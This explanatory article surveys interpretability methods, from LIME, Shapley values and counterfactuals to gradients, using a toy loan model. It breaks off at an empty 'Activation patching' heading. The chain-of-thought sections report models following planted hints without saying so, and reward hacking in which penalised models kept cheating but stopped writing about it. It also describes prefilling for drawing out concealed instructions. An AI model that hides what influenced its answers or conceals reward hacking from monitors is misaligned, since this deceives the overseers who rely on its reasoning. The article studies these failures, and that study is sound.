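# Explaining AI models from inside and from outside: what access to internals reveals and how readable the results are

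## What is the difference between explaining a model from outside and from inside?

Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI model produced a particular output. This is difficult because nobody writes the rules of a modern model by hand. A training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well on examples, without recording what each number is for. Researchers can study such a model from outside, by sending it inputs and examining its outputs, or from inside, by reading and altering the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

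*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) divides explanation methods into black-box methods, which explain a model from outside and need only to query it, and white-box methods, which need access to its internal structure. Camburu notes that black-box methods apply to more models and usually take less effort to set up, but they can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the model's inner workings.

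### The parts of a model

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. The lists that pass between layers are called activations, and they change with the input.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each activation therefore belongs to one layer and one position in the text. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input or an internal value changes very slightly. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient at that point is about 3.

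A model small enough to work out by hand makes these terms concrete. Suppose a lender decides on loans from three yes/no facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The input x1 records whether the applicant has a steady income, x2 whether the applicant repaid a past loan, and x3 whether the applicant's postcode falls in a certain group. Between the inputs and the output sits one "hidden" layer with two units:

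- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = x3
- output = h1

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

One applicant has a steady income and a repaid loan and lives outside the postcode group, so x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. This gives h1 = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 = 0. The output is 1, and the lender approves the loan. Another applicant has a steady income but no repaid loan and lives inside the group, so x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. This gives h1 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = ReLU(0) = 0 and h2 = 1. The output is 0, and the lender refuses the loan.

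The weights in this model are the multipliers. Unit h1 gives income and the repaid loan a weight of 1 each and the postcode a weight of 0, then subtracts 1. The output gives h1 a weight of 1 and h2 a weight of 0, so the model stores the postcode group in h2 but never uses it. An outside investigator could try all eight possible applicants and correctly conclude that the postcode makes no difference to any decision, but couldn't tell from those decisions that the hidden layer holds the postcode. An investigator who looked only at the hidden layer would find the postcode there and might wrongly conclude that the lender discriminates by it.

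### Levels of access

Several positions lie between these two. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code and training data. The table follows their scheme and adds explanation methods that other authors place at each level.

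| Access | What the investigator has | What the investigator can do | Explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input the investigator sends | Test many inputs, change one detail at a time, search for failures | Comparing answers before and after a change to the input; LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's answers near one case; Shapley values, which share credit for an output among the inputs; the model's own stated reasons |
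| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Measure how close a decision was; check what the released activations contain | Black-box methods with finer measurements; probes, which are small classifiers that look for a concept in activations |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients | Trace, switch off or replace internal parts; train the model further | Gradient maps of the input; interventions on activations; probes at any layer; sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large learned list |
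| Documents and training data | Datasets, code, design notes, results of internal tests | Trace a problem to the data or to a developer's decision; choose better tests | Accounts of where a behaviour came from, which may leave open how the model computes a given answer |

Even a little inside information can save work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time. An investigator who sees only the replies has to estimate that rate by asking repeatedly, and after 100 replies the standard error is still about 4.6 percentage points. With access to the output probabilities, the investigator could read the figure from a single query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give this as a reason for releasing these probabilities to outside evaluators.

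An investigator can have white-box access without possessing the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which the investigator can run any computation on the model through the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. In practice, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third parties' access to internals as highly limited.

Authors agree on what black-box means but disagree about most of the other terms. For example, they classify fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, in different ways. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve white-box for cases where the investigator also rewrites the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. *Frontier AI Auditing* groups custom fine-tuning with documents as outside-the-box.

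*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, departs even further. In its definitions, a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool use but no internals, and a white-box investigator has the training data as well as the weights. Saying that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little without a list of what the auditor could access.

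### Two meanings of "white-box"

Writers use "white-box" both for a model simple enough to read and for a model whose internals an investigator can access. The ambiguity comes from an older use of "black box". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret.

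*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the models that researchers generally accept as readable: decision trees, sets of if-then rules, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using only age and the number of past crimes. She says it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes in more than 130 factors and is widely used in American courts.

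A model can be readable or accessible without being both. If a company kept Rudin's three rules secret, they would still be simple enough to understand, but outsiders couldn't see them. A developer who publishes every weight of a large language model gives full access to something no one can read. From here on, "white-box" means with access to a model's internals, however complicated the model is. The toy loan model is both simple and open, so it is useful for illustration but a poor guide to how hard the work gets at scale.

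### Legibility, faithfulness and usefulness for prediction

Access describes what the investigator starts with. The resulting explanation needs to be judged separately, but papers on the subject often conflate the two.

Legibility is how easily the intended reader can correctly understand an explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a version of it from 0 to 4 for chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Gibberish scores 0, and text that the user can follow without help scores 4. The score does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a confused chain of thought full of wrong turns can score 4 if a person can follow it. Clear reasoning in a language other than the user's gets a low score.

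Guidotti and colleagues add that the reader's expertise and available time matter, since someone handling an emergency needs a simpler explanation than someone reviewing a loan at leisure. There is no agreed measure of legibility yet. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on legibility but define it differently.

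Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation loses information by approximating the model's reasoning, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails.

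Guidotti and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how accurately a simpler model imitates the outputs of the original. High fidelity is some evidence about how the original behaves but weaker evidence about how it works, because two models can agree on every output and still calculate those outputs differently. For example, replacing h1 in the loan model with the rule "take the smaller of x1 and x2" changes the arithmetic but leaves all eight decisions the same.

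Usefulness for prediction, which the literature calls simulatability, is the degree to which a person with the explanations can correctly predict the model's outputs (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts what happens when the input changes. For example, a reader who knows that the lender refused the second applicant above because they had no repaid loan should be able to say what would happen if that applicant had repaid one.

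Specific cases show that an explanation can have any one of the three qualities without the other two. This makes it hard to maintain, as some researchers do, that usefulness is part of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view on which simulatability, meaning how well an explanation helps people or language models predict a model's behavior, is a special case of faithfulness.

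The most familiar explanations of language models are readable but don't draw on access to the model's internals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a dilemma involving pedestrians in which a model explained its choice in readable prose. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question. The paper's overall result is more favourable than this single question suggests. Across the models it tested, self-explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

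Camburu gives an extreme example of an explanation that is faithful but unreadable. One could explain any prediction of a neural network by writing out the full chain of functions it applied to the input. This explanation would be exact, but no person could read it or use it unaided to predict the network's next answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system whose explanations come close to being useful and nothing more. It highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better with it because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlighted words had no special part in producing those answers. If the highlights were replaced with two arbitrary symbols, one for right and one for wrong, a reader who knows what the symbols mean and knows the true answer to a yes/no question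 could work out the model's output every time, even though the symbols don't explain it.

Explanations that match a model's predictions but misdescribe its calculation probably do more harm, because people are likely to trust an explanation that reads well and predicts well. Rudin writes that most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, a rule that cites race could match many of the predictions while misdescribing the calculation. She suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS is proprietary, so Rudin could say only that it may well not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

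### Why access and legibility tend to pull apart

A model's output, such as a refusal, a diagnosis or a paragraph of English, is already in terms that people use. Emmons and colleagues scored the chains of thought of five models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly, and average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the five models, as was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave similar results in a second round of grading. Emmons and colleagues caution that their measure might overstate how easy models are to monitor in practice. Written output also does not necessarily stay readable. DeepSeek-R1, another of the five, occasionally switched into Chinese regardless of the user's language, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites evidence that chains of thought may be drifting away from ordinary language.

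Activations have no such advantage at first. A value of 0.83 at position 2,000 in a list means nothing to a reader until somebody works out which inputs raise it and what happens when it changes. Unit h2 in the loan model has a plain meaning only because its designer wrote h2 = x3, and nobody makes that kind of assignment in a trained network.

Tools that produce readable features have to add the meaning afterwards, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is trained only to rebuild each activation from a few features, whether or not anyone can understand them. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and names what they have in common. The name may describe what the feature does, or only something that tends to occur alongside it. Access to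 internals therefore brings the investigator closer to the computation but adds an interpretation step that can introduce new errors.

The opposition is a tendency with exceptions. Some inside methods produce pictures that are easy to take in, such as saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. A viewer can see which part of the photograph mattered, but not why the network would label it a dog or a musical instrument.

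## What can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

An outside investigator can change an input, send it to the model again and compare the answers. The toy loan model uses three yes/no facts, so eight queries cover every possible applicant. With thirty facts the number passes one billion, so practical methods test a sample of inputs and summarise the results. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations each produce a different kind of summary. With a language model, the investigator can also read the chain of thought or ask the model to explain its answer.

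### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around it. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the procedure for a model that classifies texts is roughly this:

1. List the words in the text.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
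3. Send every copy to the model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a small number of words.

The fit minimises the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]². Here f(z) is the model's output, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. The investigator chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of the fitted formula are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means the word pushed the model towards its prediction. For images, the procedure greys out patches instead of deleting words.

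Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME revealed a problem that this figure alone would not have exposed. One of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

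The coefficients of a linear explanation depend on what the investigator counts as "nearby", even when the loan model stays the same. One approved applicant has x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. Removing one or both of the facts that are present gives three more versions of this applicant, and the model outputs 1 for the original and 0 for the others. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit is −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2. If each removed fact halves a version's weight, both coefficients rise to 2/3. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies this kind of problem and concludes that users should not overlook the uncertainty in how LIME produces its explanations.

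The equal-weight formula also gives 3/4 for the original applicant, although the model's output is 1. A linear formula cannot match a rule that requires two conditions at once. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case in question. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. A good fit does not help if the list of parts leaves out what matters. In their example, no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

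### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. In an explanation the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. The value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. One simple way to calculate it is to give the inputs in S their real values and set the rest to a baseline, such as zero. The formula is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the output changes when input i arrives, and taking the average.

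For the approved applicant and an all-zero baseline, the output goes from 0 to 1 only when the second of the two required facts is added. Steady income is added after the repaid loan in half of the orders, so x1 gets 1/2. Likewise, x2 gets 1/2, and x3 gets 0. A bar chart of these values is easy to read, and the values add up to the output, but other rules give the same chart.

| Rule | Output at x1 = x2 = 1 | Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 | Output after setting x1 to 0 |
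|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model: both facts required | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2: each fact adds half | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| Larger of x1 and x2: either fact is enough | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |

An applicant who saw only the chart could not tell whether losing a steady income would be fatal to the application or harmless. One more query, with x1 set to 0, distinguishes all three rules. Camburu makes the same point with film reviews and compares Shapley values with "minimal sufficient subsets", the smallest sets of inputs that alone produce the same prediction. Under the loan model, the only such set contains both facts, whereas under the "larger of" rule, each fact is sufficient alone. However, these subsets don't distinguish the loan model from the averaging rule.

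Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using Shapley values. They considered explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers up, and they required three properties. The numbers plus a starting value must equal the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If an input contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other inputs are present, its number must not be lower in that model. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this result holds only after somebody has fixed v(S), and that the choice of v(S) affects the answer.

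The choice can decide whether a lender appears to discriminate. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output among cases that share the known values. Suppose that half of all applicants live in the postcode group, that nobody inside it has a steady income and everybody outside it does, and that half of each group have repaid a loan. The average output is then 1/4, and the approved applicant's Shapley values are 1/6 for income, 5/12 for the repaid loan and 1/6 for the postcode. The postcode gets as much credit as income, even though the model gives it a weight of zero, because knowing the postcode reveals the income. Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation that treats the inputs as independent, which brings the postcode's value back to 0. Each figure is correct for its own definition of v(S), so a chart that doesn't state the definition can mislead its reader.

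Calculating Shapley values exactly is expensive, because the number of sets doubles with each new input and passes one million at twenty inputs. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for black-box models, estimates them with a version of LIME's regression. It drops LIME's penalty for using many inputs and gives each combination the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of inputs present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the real input. In the loan model, with the all-zero baseline, this rules out the 3/4 that LIME produced and gives coefficients of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries than direct sampling for similar accuracy. Some other members of the SHAP family speed up the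 calculation by using a model's weights or structure, so a report of "SHAP values" does not by itself mean that the investigator worked from outside.

LIME and SHAP both rely on removing inputs, which can change the meaning of those that remain. Camburu imagines a model that scores only the smell of a beer and attaches each opinion word to the nearest aspect. Given "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3 because of the word "peculiar". Yet the Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the magnitude of the value for "peculiar" (−0.13), because when "Tastes" is deleted, the model attaches "horrible" to the smell, which it never does in the full sentence. Developers who want to hide what a model relies on can also make its LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

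### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the refused applicant with a steady income but no repaid loan, it would be "If you had repaid a past loan, the lender would have approved you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They doubted that people without technical training could use local approximations like LIME's, and wanted an explanation that a person could act on without understanding the model.

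To find one, they search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. They increase λ step by step, which makes missing the desired output more and more costly, until the search finds an input that is close enough to it. For d they add up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies in the data. This measure favours changing a few inputs and leaving the rest alone, so the resulting sentence stays short.

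Their main example is a small neural network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The target was an average predicted grade. With an ordinary distance measure, the search gave one student a race of −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. Even with race restricted to 0 or 1, its explanation for another student required raising a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the better measure and the same restriction, the explanations became sensible. One student, whose predicted grade was above the average, would have reached it with an LSAT score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. Another would have needed to be white and to have a score of 33.5 instead of 28.0.

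That last explanation is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. An explanation that doesn't mention race does not rule out such dependence. The white students' explanations did not mention it, although the same network produced their predictions. A counterfactual shows only one way to change an outcome, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several.

The advice can also be unrealistic. The search treats the inputs as independent, so it may suggest a higher income without the change of career that would bring it. In images, a change too small for people to see can flip a classifier's answer, and pointing it out would explain very little. Wachter and colleagues therefore want x′ to be plausible as well as close, and they say the method won't be reliable for images until researchers understand natural images better.

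The finished explanation uses only inputs and outputs, but Wachter and colleagues used gradients to find it quickly. An outsider without gradients could try changes one after another, but this would take more queries. The same method of editing the input and comparing the outputs works on language model prompts, and another model can propose the edits automatically.

### Questioning a language model

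The simplest way to investigate a language model is to ask it why it gave an answer. The reply is also generated text, and it is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the earlier answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports gains in prediction, which suggests that such replies can still be informative.

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the token's probability, so a single reply may not be representative. Sampling many replies to the same question shows how often each answer or reason appears, and may reveal a statement that occurs in only one reply out of fifty. But agreement between replies is weak evidence of truth, since a model can give the same wrong reason every time.

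Prefilling gives the investigator more control by letting them write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. For example, if developers have trained a model to conceal an instruction, the investigator might begin the reply with "The instruction I was given is". Because the reply already reads as if the model had agreed to answer, the continuation may reveal something that a direct question would not.

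Raw text completion removes the conversation format. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. An investigator can leave out these markers and submit the opening of any document, such as a diary or an internal memo, for the model to continue. The continuation may lack habits the model learned for conversations, such as refusing certain requests.

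Both techniques produce leads that need checking. An opening that introduces a secret can prompt the model to make one up, so a sensible control is to give the same opening to a similar model that has no secret. If both models write the same kind of confession, it isn't evidence that the first model has a secret.

Papers usually call prefilling and raw completion "black-box" because neither uses weights, activations or gradients, but many public interfaces don't offer either. If a study's successful black-box methods included prefilling, an ordinary customer with a chat window may not be able to repeat the result.

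### How often stated reasons leave out the cause

A chain of thought looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the reasoning is part of the text from which the model generates its answer and can therefore affect that answer. But other parts of the prompt can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask a question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they biased the prompts with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers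 shifted towards the cues, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Unlike the models of 2023, reasoning models are specially trained to write long chains of thought before answering. This training does not always solve the problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that the question contained no hints, while its answer followed one. Young reports that Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. In the cases where a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

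Young repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, a remark about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

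How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. It acknowledged the unauthorised answer in 79.4% of cases and the grader's expected answer in 77.7%, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9% and the supposed earlier conversation in 35.5%. This is a problem for anyone who relies on chains of thought to find everyday bias, because deference to an authority or to an earlier answer is probably more common in ordinary use than a stolen answer key.

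These percentages vary with the study and the grading method, so none should be read as a fixed property of a model. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The 69.7% comes from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while keyword matching combined with three other judge models gave 82.6% on the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to show which method was more accurate. The studies agree that a reasoning model can follow a hint without mentioning it, and that this is not rare.

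Readers who see only the final answer, without the reasoning, learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and in the answer separately, across 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young reports a similar gap, but the two papers' data probably overlap, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Keywords are also a crude test, because a text can mention a professor without relying on the professor's opinion.

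Another way to examine a model's reasoning is to compare it across opposite answers to the same question. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the step-by-step reasoning stayed highly similar when the answer flipped, and only the final attribution changed. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning became significantly less similar. If nearly the same argument can precede either answer, a reader can't use it to work out why the model chose one.

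### Why chains of thought are still informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission in a chain of thought as unfaithfulness. A chain of thought has to compress an enormous calculation into a few paragraphs, so it will leave out some things that mattered, but they argue that it can still describe part of what the model did. They tested this mainly on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeated part of the work on two larger ones.

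One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed this one, and the share reached 60% for one small model and 72% for a larger one. Another test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test and could be tested this way passed. This second test requires changing the model's weights, so an outsider who has only the text cannot run it.

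Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, this happened close to 90% of the time for Google's gemma-3-4b and the professor's opinion. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint all along and that single samples left it out. But the rise could also come from chance. If each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent samples would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone should produce growth for every kind of hint, but there would be almost no growth for hints that each sample had a near-zero chance of mentioning. Repeated sampling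 is a useful way to look for hidden influences, and a single explanation remains unreliable.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping parts of the input. Let x be the original question, c the reasoning written for it, and c_h the reasoning written when the question included a hint. They selected cases in which c_h does not mention the hint. They then gave the model the original question with c_h inserted and measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose:

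indirect effect = average of [ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]

Neither term includes the hint in the question, so any rise must come through the reasoning. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task. The hint had therefore shaped the reasoning, which helped produce the answer, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. Other results were less uniform, and for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, metadata hints had a negative effect.

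The model that graded mentions of the hint was poor at it. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real mentions (its recall). Zaman and Srivastava reran the three-dots and forgetting tests on cases where the hint's words did not appear at all and got the same overall result.

This evidence is compatible with the hint studies because the two measure different things. A chain of thought can be a cause of the answer and still leave out the influence that a reader most needs to know about. If a drug company's claim in the prompt influenced a medical recommendation, an explanation that omits the claim may be worse than none for someone deciding whether to trust the recommendation, even if the rest of the explanation is accurate.

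Even a partial account of its reasoning can be enough to monitor a model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In programming tasks, monitors that could read the chain of thought detected reward hacking more effectively than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. The same work found that if developers penalise a model during training for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model may learn to keep cheating and stop writing about it.

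### When different models give the same answers

Every method above depends on some difference in outputs. If two models give the same outputs for every input, with the same probabilities, no outside test can tell them apart. In the loan model, unit h2 stores the postcode without affecting the output, so deleting it would not change the results of LIME, KernelSHAP or counterfactual searches run with the same settings.

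Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant may not care about a stored postcode that never affects a decision, but it may matter a lot to someone who has to approve the next version of the model. Changing the weight that connects h2 to the output from 0 to −1 would make the lender refuse qualified applicants from the postcode group, while a model without h2 would need a new connection to the postcode before it could do the same.

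The problem takes a more practical form for language models, because nobody can try all the inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts. Two models might agree on every prompt an investigator sends but behave differently on one that contains a particular phrase. More queries make the investigator more likely to find the phrase, but a finite set of matching answers cannot prove that no such phrase exists.

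## What do gradients and internal interventions reveal about causes?

An investigator with the loan model's weights can see by looking at them that the output ignores the postcode in h2. A network with millions of weights is too large to read this way, so researchers find which parts affect the output by computing gradients or by intervening. Intervening means replacing an internal value and letting the rest of the calculation run as usual.

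| Method | Access needed | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Gradients of the model's output with respect to its input | One number per input, often drawn as a heatmap | How fast does the output change when this input changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | The same gradients at many points between a baseline and the real input | One number per input | How much of the difference in output from the baseline belongs to this input? |
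| Activation patching | Reading and overwriting activations | The change in output for each part replaced | What would the output be if this part had the value it takes on another input? |
| Attribution patching and relevance patching (RelP) | Activations and a backward pass through the network | An estimate of that change for every part at once | Roughly the same as for activation patching |
| Steering vectors | Reading activations and adding to them | The model's altered behaviour | What does the model do when its activations move in this direction? |

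### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency is the simplest of these methods. It computes ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score for one answer, such as "husky", and x is the input. One backward pass, from output to input, gives the gradient for every part of the input. For an image, colouring each pixel by its gradient produces a saliency map. Words can't change by small amounts, so for a language model researchers take gradients with respect to the numbers that represent each token and combine them into one score per token.

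For the approved applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, raising either input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. The gradients for x1 and x2 are therefore both 1, and the gradient for x3 is 0. The three gradients sum to 2 although the output is 1, so they are not shares of the output.

At x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the number going into the ReLU is −1. Small changes leave it below zero, so both gradients are 0, even though both inputs matter to the decision. The applicant with a steady income but no repaid loan is at the corner of the ReLU, where the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Common software returns 0 there, so a saliency chart would give the repaid loan no importance, although it is all this applicant needs for approval.

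An outsider can estimate input gradients by slightly changing one input value at a time and comparing the outputs, if the interface returns precise numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so this would take more than 150,000 queries instead of one backward pass. Inside access saves a great deal of work here, but an outsider could get the same information from the outputs.

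### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with flat regions by looking at more than one point. The investigator chooses a baseline input x̄ that represents missing information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The attribution for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

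This is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the total change in the input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over perhaps 10 or 20 steps.

For the approved applicant and an all-zero baseline, x1 and x2 both equal α along the line, so the ReLU's input is 2α − 1. The gradients for x1 and x2 are 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, so each averages 1/2. The attributions are 1/2 for income, 1/2 for the repaid loan and 0 for the postcode.

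These numbers add up to 1, which is the output for the applicant minus the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x̄)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that completeness is a theorem about the method, not a finding about any dataset. It holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one, so numbers that add up are not evidence that a particular explanation is useful.

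The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. If the baseline is an applicant with a steady income and no repaid loan, income does not change along the line and gets 0, while the repaid loan gets 1. The path matters too, because starting with both at zero and raising income first, then the repaid loan, also gives 0 and 1. A chart of integrated gradients is hard to interpret unless the investigator states the baseline.

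With the all-zero baseline and the straight line, the chart is identical to the Shapley chart that an outsider could compute from eight queries. The first calculation used the model's gradients and the second used only its answers, but a reader would find both charts equally easy to understand, so how much access a method uses is separate from how readable its results are.

### Activation patching

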